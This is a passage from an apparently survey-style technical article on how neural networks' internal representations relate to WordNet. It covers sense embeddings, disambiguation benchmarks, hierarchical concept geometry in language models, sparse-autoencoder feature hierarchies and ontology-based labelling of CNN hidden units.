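If the tokenizer splits the word into pieces, the method first averages their vectors. To disambiguate a new occurrence, it calculates the word's vector in its sentence and chooses the closest sense vector.

Annotated text contains only some of WordNet's senses, so the method uses WordNet's structure to extend the vectors to the rest. According to *LIAAD at SemDeep-5 Challenge* (2019), a companion paper, the full set covers more than 117,000 senses. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021), by the same group, describes the method as the first nearest-neighbour method to use a transformer's internal vectors and clearly beat the best systems of its time. It also reports further gains from later methods. One of them, SensEmBERT, used BabelNet to reduce the need for annotated text but covered only nouns.

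The quality of an averaged vector depends on the annotations, which usually come from SemCor, a corpus with about 226,000 sense labels. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, had GPT-5.5 relabel all of it, and its labels differed from the originals 21% of the time. The differences alone don't show which labels are wrong, but retraining BEM, a disambiguation system from 2020, on the new labels raised its accuracy from 77.7% to 81.1% on a test set that people had labelled years earlier. The gains were on words used in a sense other than the one WordNet lists first, so the original labels apparently favour the first sense too often. If so, vectors averaged from SemCor include some examples of the wrong sense.

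Philippov and colleagues also trained Glite LENS, a modern model related to these methods. It has two small transformers, one that encodes the word in its sentence and one that encodes each candidate sense's gloss, synonyms and examples. A candidate's score is the dot product of the two vectors. Because the second transformer builds its vectors from dictionary text, it can produce vectors for senses that appear in no annotated sentence. Glite LENS reached 83.6% on the same test set, compared with 79.0% for BEM as originally published. It can calculate the dictionary's vectors once and store them, which reduces the cost to about 13 cents per million words.

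### What a flat map of senses distorts

A sense vector has hundreds of coordinates, so it must be reduced to two dimensions to be plotted on a page. In *Visualising WordNet Embeddings*, Veres used t-SNE, a common method for doing this, to map AutoExtend's vectors for 73,747 lexemes. The full map was too dense to be useful. A second map showed only 248 senses that people had used as tags for web bookmarks.

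Some neighbours on the smaller map make sense. "Boring", in the sense of drilling for oil, is close to "extraction", whereas word2vec's vector for "boring" is near "uninteresting" and "dull". Veres also suggests that a path from crime through corruption and government to revolution may reflect cause and effect. The map offers little support for this, because t-SNE uses only distances, which have no direction, and the four words could be close simply because they all relate to politics and law.

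No flat map can preserve all the distances between the vectors. At most three points on a plane can be equally far from one another, compared with 301 in a space of 300 dimensions, so ten equally unrelated senses would appear at unequal distances on the map. t-SNE prioritises keeping close neighbours together and adjusts its scale to how crowded each region is. The size of a cluster and the gap between two distant clusters are therefore poor guides to the original vectors. The layout can also change with the settings and the random starting positions.

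Even close neighbours may change. For "listening", Veres gives the five nearest senses on the map and the five nearest in the original space:

| On the t-SNE map | In the original 300 dimensions |
|---|---|
| sensing | percussion (tapping the body for diagnosis) |
| taste | auscultation (listening to sounds inside the body) |
| lipreading | moralism |
| fingering | lipreading |
| swell (in music) | rehearing |

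Only "lipreading" appears in both columns. Veres prefers the map's neighbours and proposes using distances on the map to measure similarity, but the published examples are hand-picked. They may show that compression sometimes gives a more pleasing list. They also show that two senses close together on the map may not have similar vectors.

### Scales between opposites

A reader may want to know where a vector lies on familiar scales, such as from good to bad or from hot to cold. Psychologists have long asked people to rate words in this way, with a technique called the semantic differential. *The POLAR Framework* (2020) applies the idea to word embeddings. It takes a set of opposites and subtracts one word's vector from the other's to get a direction for each scale. If the rows of a matrix $D$ are these directions and $w$ is a word's vector, the word's positions on the scales, $e$, are the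 solution of

$$D^\top e = w, \qquad e = (D^\top)^{+} w,$$

where the superscript plus denotes the pseudo-inverse, which gives the closest available solution when no exact one exists.

For example, suppose the cold-to-hot direction is (2, 0) and the quiet-to-loud direction is (1, 1). A word at (3, 1) scores 1 on each scale, because (2, 0) and (1, 1) add up to (3, 1). Solving for all the scales together corrects for their overlap. Measuring the word against each direction separately would count part of its loudness as heat.

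The rewritten vectors performed about as well as the originals on most language tasks, and sometimes better, which suggests that they became more readable while keeping most of the information that made them useful.

*SensePOLAR* (2023) extends the method to contextual embeddings and uses pairs of opposite senses instead of opposite words. "Light" is the opposite of "heavy" in one sense and of "dark" in another, and a scale built from the word alone would mix the two senses. It derives the vector for each sense from example sentences.

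The labels on the scales can mislead. "Physics" scores towards "male" on the scale from female to male, which reflects the contexts where the word appears in the training text rather than its definition. *SensePOLAR* also reports that some scores disagree with human judgement, and that the results depend on the choice of opposites and example sentences. A scale can therefore reveal a bias in the vectors, but its two end words don't fully explain what it measures. The scores give a profile of a word, so choosing a dictionary sense would require a further comparison.

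### Definitions written by a model

A model can also write a definition instead of selecting one. *SEMBENCH* (Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues, 2026) traces this task to work in 2017 that generated a definition from a single static word vector, to make such vectors easier to interpret. One vector for all the senses of a word did not provide enough information, so later systems also received a sentence containing the word. Recent systems use large language models.

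Zubillaga and colleagues turn the task into an automatic test with four steps:

1. The program picks one sense of an ambiguous word from a dictionary.
2. The language model receives the definition and writes a sentence that uses the word in that sense.
3. The model then receives only the word, its part of speech and the new sentence, and writes a definition.
4. A separate network converts definitions into vectors. The model passes if its definition is closer to the original than to the definition of another sense of the same word.

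The best open model they tested scored about 95% in English, where guessing would give 50%. To see whether the test measures something general, they compared its ranking of models with the ranking from an established test of word meaning. The rank correlation was 0.93 for English and 0.77 for Spanish (1 means the same order). It was lower for Basque, which has much less text available.

A generated definition doesn't need an existing entry, and the same comparison of vectors can link it to the closest gloss in WordNet and so to a synset. As an explanation of an activation, however, it has the same weakness as a verbalizer that draws on the prompt, because the model reads the whole sentence before it writes the definition.

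### How well current models separate senses

Language models can now choose the right sense of a word from a list about as reliably as the labels allow. Philippov and colleagues gave 57 models a word in context and all its WordNet senses. The table compares the leading models with older specialised systems on 4,861 test items. In the coarse scores, a choice is correct if it falls under the same broader meaning as the right sense.

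| System | WordNet senses | Coarse meanings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| ConSeC (2021) | 84.9% | 93.9% |
| BEM (2020) | 79.7% | 91.0% |
| Always the most frequent sense | 61.6% | 76.6% |

The top three are statistically indistinguishable. Open models are close behind, with Gemma 4 31B at 93.4%. The list puts the most frequent sense first, but shuffling it changed the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.2 points on average, so they were not just picking the first option.

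Much of the recent improvement comes from better labels. The same answers from GPT-5.5 score 85.4% against the original labels, 91.8% against a 2022 revision, and 95.6% after professional lexicographers corrected 211 more labels. For instance, in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", the earlier label treated "study" as the activity of investigating. All three lexicographers read it as the written report, which the next sentence of the text mentions.

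This last revision could favour language models, because the lexicographers reviewed only items where several versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the label. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the items were selected, gained 3.3 points from the revision, nearly as much as GPT-5.5, which gained 3.8.

Models are worse at telling a word's senses apart when the prompt doesn't list them. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) asked six open models whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. When the senses were broad and the models could explain their answers, they averaged 78.5% without a list of possible senses and 84.9% with one. Llama 3 70B improved from 85.9% to 95.3%. With WordNet's finer senses, the average with a list was only about 71%.

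Many of the errors came from distinctions that were too fine. One model separated a social club from a club that makes administrative decisions, while human annotators treated both as the same kind of organisation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models often interpret both uses correctly but lack a standard for how large a difference should count. They acknowledge that the list may also help simply by adding information about the word.

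Word sense induction, in which a program groups many sentences containing a word by meaning without a dictionary, is harder still. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, tested this on text from SemCor, keeping the natural mix of common and rare senses. Their score combines precision and recall, each averaged over all occurrences of a word. For each occurrence, precision is the share of its group that has the same sense, and recall is the share of that sense's occurrences that are in the group.

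Putting every occurrence of a word into one group scored 73.6, compared with 73.0 for the best earlier system, 66.9 for GPT-4o and 64.2 for Llama 3.3 70B. The single group scores well because most words in ordinary text are used mainly in one sense. If nine of ten occurrences share a sense, one group has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.82, which combine to 0.90 even though the program has not distinguished any senses.

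Only methods that used Wiktionary, the volunteer-written online dictionary, beat the single group. The best method took example sentences from Wiktionary, kept examples of the same sense together, and made as many groups as Wiktionary had senses for the word. It scored 76.0 on separate test data, against 74.4 for the single group. The language models in this study are older than the leaders in the table above. Each also had to sort all of a word's sentences in one prompt, which the Llama models did poorly beyond about 300 examples. Induction was unsolved for these systems, but the study doesn't establish how well the leading models of 2026 would do.

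When displaying a network's states, it is more practical to supply WordNet's list of senses than to have the model determine how many meanings a word like "bank" has, because the list makes the model's task much easier.

### An illustration: from the token "bank" to a dictionary entry

The following example combines these methods to add a dictionary entry to a lens readout. The vectors are invented and have only two numbers each. Suppose the prompt is about someone fishing, and a lens shows "bank" among the top words at a middle layer.

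1. **Rejoin fragments.** "Bank" is a complete word, so the program can keep it as it is. If the lens had shown "phot", the program would first have to find the whole word, for instance with Concept Lens. Skipping this step is risky because "phot" is also a unit of illumination, and a dictionary that lists the unit would supply a confident but wrong entry.
2. **Find the lemma.** The lemma is the form under which a dictionary lists a word. The program converts "Banks" or "banks" to "bank" and retrieves its senses, ten for the noun and eight for the verb. A single token doesn't reveal its part of speech, so all eighteen remain candidates.
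3. **Compare with sense vectors.** The program measures the cosine similarity between the activation and the vector of each sense. The activation is (0.8, 0.6), and the table shows two of the candidates. All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine is just the sum of the products.
4. **Attach the entry.** The river sense wins. The program adds its gloss, "sloping land, especially beside a body of water", and its hypernym synset, "slope, incline, side".

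| Sense of "bank" | Sense vector | Calculation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| finance | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |

The third step would be easy for most words. Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar report that about 83% of the words in WordNet 3.0 have only one sense, although common words tend to have more.

The comparison is meaningful only if the sense vectors come from the same model and layer as the activation. Even then, the two could differ when the meaning is the same, because sense vectors usually come from positions where the model has just read the word, whereas a lens may show "bank" when the word is absent from the text. One remedy would be to average activations from passages that stop just before "bank" would appear in a known sense, as the template lens does for whole words.

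One could test separately whether the model uses the river sense by replacing the river direction with the finance direction and checking whether the model starts to write about money.

**Missing words.** The program can't attach an entry or a sense vector that doesn't exist. When Rothe and Schütze matched WordNet with a word2vec vocabulary of three million words and phrases, only 54,570 of WordNet's 147,478 words had a vector. WordNet also lacked inflected forms, such as "cars", and many names. The program can look up an inflected form by its lemma, but it needs another resource, such as BabelNet, for the missing names.

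WordNet splits some senses so finely that a sentence may not settle which is meant, such as the bank as an institution and the bank as a building. Philippov and colleagues found that all three lexicographers chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the 363 hardest items in their test. Merging closely related senses raised agreement to 63.1%. In one case, two lexicographers read "evidence" in a report about a jury as everyday grounds for belief, while the third chose the legal sense. A display could show the broader meaning whenever the top scores are close.

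**Concepts with no entry.** A network can represent concepts that have no dictionary entry. In the Dallas example, some features promote saying the name of a capital, and WordNet has an entry for "capital" but none for being about to name one. A nearest-neighbour search still returns the closest sense, however poor the match, so the program needs a minimum score below which it leaves the entry blank.

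Current accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well a program would recognise such cases, because the benchmark requires an answer to every item and Philippov and colleagues removed the 27 items for which at least two lexicographers could not choose a sense.

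## Measurements of how far a model's internal geometry matches WordNet

Retrofitting uses WordNet to change a model's vectors, but researchers can also measure how well the unmodified vectors agree with WordNet. Some studies check whether related words have vectors that are close together. Others check whether the vectors reflect which of two concepts is more general.

### Counting neighbours that WordNet lists as related

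Ghader and Monz (2019), in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, used the simplest measure. They had translation models process 100,000 sentences and saved the vector for each occurrence of each word. For an occurrence of the word $w$, they found the ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, $N$. They then counted how many of these were in $R_w$, the set of synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms (more specific terms) that WordNet lists for $w$:

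$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|N \cap R_w|}{|N|}.$$

If six of the ten neighbours of "car" are words such as "automobile" and "taxi", the coverage is 0.6.

On English text, the average was 67% for a transformer and 24% for a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. On German text, with WordNet's German counterpart, GermaNet, the averages were 74% and 51%.

A model can score low and still represent words well, because vectors can also be close for grammatical reasons. Ghader and Monz compared the phrase structure around each word with the phrase structure around its nearest neighbours in vector space, on a scale where 1 means identical. In English the recurrent network scored higher (0.38 against 0.31), so its vectors apparently reflect grammar more strongly. In German the two networks scored almost the same.

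The measure is also coarse. $R_w$ combines all the senses of a word, so "slope" counts as a good neighbour for "bank" even in a sentence about loans. Hypernyms and hyponyms count equally, so high coverage doesn't show that the vectors distinguish general terms from specific ones.

### The step from a general concept to a specific one

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a geometric form for that distinction. They studied the unembedding, which has one fixed vector per token, and treated each WordNet synset as a set of tokens. The set for "animal" contains every word in the vocabulary that WordNet files anywhere below that synset. If $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ is the vector for the whole concept, their claim is that

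$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

The vector for a general concept is orthogonal (at a right angle) to the step from it to a more specific one. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0, 0) and "bird" is (1, 1, 0). The step between them is (0, 1, 0), and its dot product with (1, 0, 0) is zero. The bird vector is the animal vector plus this step, so "animal" and "bird" are not orthogonal to each other.

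The reason to expect this is how a model scores tokens. Adding the animal vector to the final activation should make all animal words more probable without favouring birds over mammals. If "mammal" is (1, 0, 1), adding (1, 0, 0) raises the scores of a token at (1, 1, 0) and a token at (1, 0, 1) by 1 each, so their relative probability stays the same. Park and colleagues prove that concept vectors that work this way must be orthogonal in the sense above. They do not show whether real models have such vectors.

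To find out, they first transformed the unembedding vectors $\gamma(y)$ of all tokens $y$:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y) - \mathrm{mean}(\gamma)\big).$$

This step, called whitening, centres the vectors and rescales them so that the vocabulary as a whole varies equally in every direction. The model's predictions stay the same if the activations are changed to match. But the orthogonality disappears if the vectors are centred but not rescaled.

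The main tests used Gemma-2B and the 593 noun and 364 verb synsets that had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each synset, Park and colleagues estimated a vector from 70% of the words and measured the other 30% along it, on a scale where a perfect member scores 1. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0, so a vector estimated from some animal words, for example, also picks out other animal words. When they shuffled the tokens' vectors, the held-out words also scored close to 0. Tests on LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results.

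They also calculated that adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raises the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, and changes the log odds of reptiles over mammals by only −0.06. This independence holds only on average, however. The second figure has a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for a particular mammal and a particular reptile could easily shift by a factor of three.

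### Whether orthogonality is just a property of high dimensions

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to orthogonal. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this near-orthogonality and the whitening step explain the findings. They repeated the analysis with emotions and found that joy looked orthogonal to sadness, though one would expect opposites to point in opposing directions. Categories of random objects formed the same neat shapes as animal categories, and the animal categories still formed them when the unembedding was random and untrained.

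The objection holds against one part of the original claim, that sibling categories such as mammals, birds and fish form the corners of a polytope (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent). Any three points that are not on one line form a triangle, so finding one is weak evidence for this claim.

This objection is weaker against the claim about parents and children. Two unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, but here one of the two vectors is a difference that includes the other. If the parent is (1, 0) and an unrelated child is (0, 1), the step from parent to child is (−1, 1), and its cosine with the parent is −0.71. High dimensions alone would therefore give a clearly negative cosine rather than zero. When Park and colleagues paired each concept with a random parent, the cosine was indeed far from zero.

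In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Park also pointed out that the plot of emotions had not used an estimated vector for joy. When vectors for both emotions were estimated from the critics' own word lists, the cosine between the sadness vector and the difference "sadness minus joy" was 0.68. The cosine between the sadness and joy vectors was 0.22, so they still didn't point in opposing directions.

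Golechha and colleagues have a better argument in a made-up example. Six tokens, a to f, have vectors that are all orthogonal to one another. An invented category, "blegg", contains a, b and c, and its subcategory "lant" contains only a. If each category's vector is the average of its members, then on the first three coordinates (the others are zero)

$$\text{blegg} = \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13\right), \qquad \text{lant} - \text{blegg} = \left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13\right),$$

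and the product is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The categories are meaningless, but the orthogonality appears anyway because every lant is also a blegg. (The original example adds the members' vectors instead of averaging them, which gives −2, but the average is closer to the estimate that Park and colleagues use.)

Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked adequate baselines, and the second version added them. One control shuffled the vectors among the tokens, which removes the meaning of the categories but keeps the overlap between their word lists. Another also reduced the overlap by drawing a separate 70% sample of words for each synset, so the parent's sample lacked some of the child's words. The table shows the cosine between the parent and the step to the child.

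| Vectors | All words | Separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| Real vectors, true parent | near 0 | near 0 |
| Real vectors, random parent | far from 0 | far from 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, true parent | near 0 | about −0.2 |

The left column supports the critics, because meaningless categories pass the test as easily as real ones. The right column supports Park and colleagues. The estimate of the animal vector hardly changes when some animal words are missing, because the words have something in common. Shuffled words don't, so their estimate depends on which words are in the sample. The abstract by Golechha and colleagues therefore goes too far in calling the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". But the evidence for a semantic hierarchy is the gap between about 0 and about −0.2, which is much more modest than the near-perfect orthogonality in the original plots.

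### An explanation from word co-occurrence

Even a genuine match with WordNet could have a simple cause. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near one another in text. For two words $i$ and $j$, they compare the probability of finding them together, $P_{ij}$, with the probability expected by chance, $P_i P_j$:

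$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}.$$

The value is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that occur together three times as often as that. On average, it falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in WordNet. For example, "tree" and "plant" occur together more often than "tree" and "organism".

Earlier work showed that word2vec in effect learns vectors whose products approximate $M$. If $M$ depends only on distance in WordNet, the vector for "animal" has the same product with the vectors for "bird" and "fish", because both are one step below "animal" in the simplified tree that Nava and Wyart use. The animal vector is therefore orthogonal to the difference between the other two. Park and colleagues predict this orthogonality for sibling concepts, and here it follows without any assumption about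 what the vectors are used for.

The theory also predicts that the directions along which a set of word vectors varies most capture broad distinctions before fine ones. In a small tree of organisms, every word should have the same sign along the first direction. The second direction should separate plants from animals, and the next two should separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

Nava and Wyart tested this on 15-word trees sampled from WordNet, using up to 5,000 for each starting word. They left out ambiguous words. The leading directions of both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding matched the prediction much better than they did with shuffled words. The match in Gemma held with and without whitening, so it avoids one of the criticisms of the earlier work.

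They then applied Park and colleagues' parent–child test to artificial vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve. The cosines were again close to but not exactly zero, and random parents again gave very different values.

These results weaken the case that a match with WordNet is a sign of understanding. Word2vec only records which words tend to appear together, yet its vectors show the same hierarchy. A language model could have this geometry without any special mechanism for reasoning that birds are animals.

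The results are compatible with language models having such knowledge. People write about birds and animals together partly because birds are animals, so the statistics of text contain real information about categories, and a model may well use it. The derivation applies only to word2vec-type embeddings. For Gemma, Nava and Wyart show a resemblance but don't explain how a transformer's training would produce it. Their conclusion that the geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it" is therefore better supported for word2vec than for language models.

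In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) study activations, because tests on the unembedding, whose vectors are fixed, can't show whether a model uses a hierarchy while it reads. They fit a linear map from the activation for a specific item at an earlier layer to the activation for its category at a later one. This also works for multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth" and the category "baseball player", which the method of Park and colleagues can't handle. They distinguish between steering a model from one category to another and passing a stricter causal test, which requires the edit to fit the rest of the hierarchy. For example, an edit that turns a baseball player into a violinist should also turn an athlete into a musician.

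### Why a specific feature can silence a general one

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. Park and colleagues point out that if the vector for "bird" contains the vector for "animal", the two directions are similar, which makes it hard for the autoencoder to learn them as separate features that both activate for a bird. They suggest using features for "animal" and for the step from "animal" to "bird" instead.

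Ordinary training can lead to a different solution. Suppose the activation for a text about a robin is (1, 1, 0), and every feature direction has length 1. With the features "animal" (1, 0, 0) and "step to bird" (0, 1, 0), the autoencoder needs a strength of 1 on each, or 2 in total. With a single bird feature along (0.71, 0.71, 0), it needs a strength of only 1.41. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but training penalises total strength, so it favours the single feature. The animal feature then responds only to animals other than birds.

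Researchers call this feature absorption. Because of it, a feature labelled "animal" would be inactive on a text about a robin, and someone reading a display could wrongly conclude that the model had not represented an animal.

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, tried to prevent this by building the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Each general feature has its own small autoencoder for more specific features, which runs only when the general feature is active. The autoencoder can then represent "corgi" as the sum of "dog" and whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. They trained it on a billion activations from Gemma 2-2B processing Wikipedia articles in several languages. It reconstructed the activations better than a standard sparse autoencoder, and some of its groups of features are easy to interpret,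 such as a general feature for marriage with more specific features for divorce and engagement.

### Hierarchies learned from images

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types of sparse autoencoder, including this one, on images instead of text. They trained the autoencoders on the internal vectors of three models: CLIP, which learned from images with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and Gemma-4 E2B.

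Most of these autoencoders produce a flat list of features, so the researchers had to build a hierarchy afterwards. They linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was active in at least 90% of the cases where the specific one was, giving more weight to strong activations. Pairs with severe absorption fail this test and are left out of the hierarchy, so the results can't show how common severe absorption is.

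The table gives the results for four of the types on CLIP, averaged over three training runs. Each autoencoder had about 6,100 features. The two Matryoshka types learn to rebuild the input several times, one with increasingly large sets of available features and the other with an increasing number of features active at once.

| Type of sparse autoencoder | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper |
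|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, larger sets of features | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, more active features | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Built-in hierarchy (Muchane and colleagues) | 6,137 | 0 |

Even the standard type learned features that formed sensible families, but nearly all of these families had just two levels. Only the second Matryoshka type produced many deeper hierarchies. Some of that depth may be repetition, because about 1,700 of its features were active on mostly the same images as a sibling. A fifth type, which picks features one at a time to explain what the previous ones left unexplained, produced no hierarchy on CLIP.

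The built-in hierarchy did badly on images. Its general features were always active alongside their specific ones, as the design requires, but many of the specific features had no recognisable subject. In one family, the general feature responded to kitchens and living rooms, but the specific features had no clear connection to either. These results don't necessarily conflict with the good examples from Wikipedia text, but they show that building in a hierarchy doesn't guarantee meaningful features.

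Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form of absorption, in which both features are active but the general one weakens as the specific one strengthens. An image with strong evidence of a tennis racket might activate "tennis" less than an image with weak evidence of one. In every type that produced a hierarchy, general and specific features rose and fell together on average, but they moved in opposite directions in a substantial number of families. The strength of a general feature can therefore mislead about how much of the general concept is present.

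To judge whether one feature is more specific than another, the researchers measured how similar the images that activate each feature are to one another. They checked this measure on the hierarchy of ImageNet, a labelled image collection whose categories come from WordNet. In 94% of parent-child pairs, the measure ranked the child as more specific. This supports the measure, but it doesn't show that the features an autoencoder finds match WordNet's categories, because these measurements don't compare the learned hierarchies with WordNet or any other reference.

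One example suggests that a model's grouping of concepts can differ from WordNet's. An autoencoder trained on CLIP grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under a general feature for "pool". These look quite different, and Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to the shared word in CLIP's training captions. WordNet lists the swimming pool and the game as separate senses.

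## Labelling hidden units with terms from an ontology, and testing the labels

Researchers named a general feature "pool" after looking at the images that activated it. Others have automated this kind of naming and then tested each name on new images. Most of them label single hidden units in convolutional networks, an image-processing design older than the transformer. A hidden unit produces one of the numbers in a layer between input and output.

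The approach goes back to Network Dissection, a 2017 method that uses images in which people have marked the pixels belonging to each colour, texture, material, part, object or scene. Each unit in a convolutional layer produces a map of where it responds in an image. Network Dissection keeps the areas of strong response and selects the concept whose marked pixels match them best. According to *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026), a later extension matched units to logical combinations of concepts and identified some units with abstract meanings and others that responded to several unrelated concepts.

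Marking pixels takes a lot of work, and the method can only choose from the concepts that people have marked. Concept induction, as Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University uses it, needs only a list of the objects in each image. It takes its labels from an ontology with about two million classes, which Hitzler and other researchers had earlier derived from Wikipedia's categories.

### Finding an expression that separates two sets of images

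Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied the method to a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, highway and skyscraper. The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection in which people have listed the visible objects. The network had 64 units in the layer they studied, close to the output, and 50 of these responded to at least one image. For each unit, the procedure is as follows:

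1. Run 1,370 images through the network and record the unit's activation for each.
2. Put images that reach at least 80% of the unit's highest activation in a positive set, and images that reach at most 20% in a negative set.
3. Link each listed object to the class with the same name in the Wikipedia hierarchy.
4. Run a reasoner, a program that draws inferences from an ontology, to find the class expression that best separates the two sets.

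An expression can be a single class, such as "skyscraper", or a combination, such as "road and car". The reasoner has no access to the pixels or the network, only to the two sets, the object lists and the hierarchy. It ranks each expression $E$ by its coverage:

$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : K \models E(p)\}| + |\{n \in N : K \not\models E(n)\}|}{|P \cup N|}.$$

$P$ and $N$ are the positive and negative sets, and $K \models E(p)$ means that the ontology and object lists $K$ entail that image $p$ satisfies the expression $E$. If "skyscraper" applies to four of the five positive images and does not apply to four of the five negative ones, its coverage is (4 + 4)/10 = 0.8.

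High coverage can be weak evidence when the negative set is much larger than the positive one. With 5 positive and 995 negative images, an expression that no image satisfies would still score 0.995. In the ADE20K study, the top label of every active unit had coverage of at least 0.96. The label "paper towels and jar" scored 0.999, but its unit responded to none of 87 new images found with that label.

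### Testing the label on new images

The researchers therefore treat the reasoner's answer as a hypothesis. They search Google Images for the label and run 80% of the results through the network. If the unit activates for at least 80% of these images, they call the label confirmed. They use the remaining 20% of the results for a statistical test.

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) follow one unit through the whole process. Its highest activation was 10.90, so positive images had to reach 8.72 (80% of that) and negative ones could not exceed 2.18 (20%). The top expression was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. The unit activated for 165 of 186 new crosswalk images (88.7%), compared with 28.9% of images found with other units' labels.

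The comparison with other images is essential, because a unit that responds to everything would pass the test with any label. An earlier version of the work, *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), had no such comparison. Eleven of its 29 units activated for more than 90% of the images found with their labels, under each of three rules for choosing the positive and negative sets, but those figures alone could not show that the labels were specific.

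The statistical test, the Mann–Whitney U test, compares every image found using the unit's own label with every image found using another label, and counts how often the first produces the higher activation. If the label were irrelevant, this would happen in about half of the pairs. For example, if the unit's activations are 5, 4 and 1 for its own label and 2, 0 and 0 for others, the first group is higher in 8 of 9 pairs. For the crosswalk unit, the median activation was 4.13 for crosswalk images and 0 for the others, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.00001).

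Dalal and colleagues probably used a lower threshold for "activates" in these results than the one they state, which is 80% of the unit's maximum. For the crosswalk unit, that threshold is 8.72. In the statistical test, they count 43 of 47 crosswalk images as activating the unit, so the average activation should be about 8 or more, but they report 4.17. The published medians are consistent with counting any activation above zero. The separate 80% rule for confirming a label would then require only that most images produce some response.

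### Comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

Dalal and colleagues also labelled the same units in two other ways. CLIP-Dissect, which needs no object lists, uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image, then gives a unit the word whose scores best match the unit's activations across the images. They also gave GPT-4 the object lists for the positive images and for a sample of the negative ones, and asked it to name what distinguished the positive set.

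| Method | Units with a confirmed label | Distinct confirmed labels | Units that also passed the statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 |

They conclude that concept induction did best, mainly because it produced more distinct labels, but GPT-4's labels passed the test on more units. Many of GPT-4's labels named a whole scene, such as "living room" or "street scene", and several units shared the same label. Concept induction named particular objects, such as "night table" or "open fireplace and coffee table". The better method therefore depends on whether one wants to label as many units as possible or to tell them apart. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

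Another argument for concept induction is that anyone can check which images satisfy an expression and which links in the ontology the match depends on. GPT-4 and CLIP are themselves neural networks, so their choices also need explaining.

### A repetition on other images

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) repeated the procedure with a different network and a different collection of scenes, SUN2012. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units, and 29 of these also passed the statistical test.

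They compare the 32 units for SUN2012 with 19 for ADE20K, but 19 is the number of distinct ADE20K labels. SUN2012 gives 32 units with 24 distinct labels, and ADE20K gives 20 units with 19. Six of the SUN2012 units share the label "snowy mountain", one of the ten scenes the network learned to recognise.

The statistical test used only about 20 new images per label. On these images, five of the 32 units fell below the 80% threshold they had passed earlier, and one of the five also failed the statistical test. Twenty-five units passed both tests on the new images. The method transfers to another network and dataset, but a unit passing the threshold once does not reliably mean it will pass again.

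### What a confirmed label proves

One SUN2012 unit, labelled "field", activated for 94% of field images, but also for 75% of images found with other labels. If 100 of 1,000 images showed a field, the unit would activate for about 94 of them and for 675 of the other 900. Of the images that activated it, 12% would show a field, barely more than the 10% of all images that do. The same calculation gives about 25% for the crosswalk unit.

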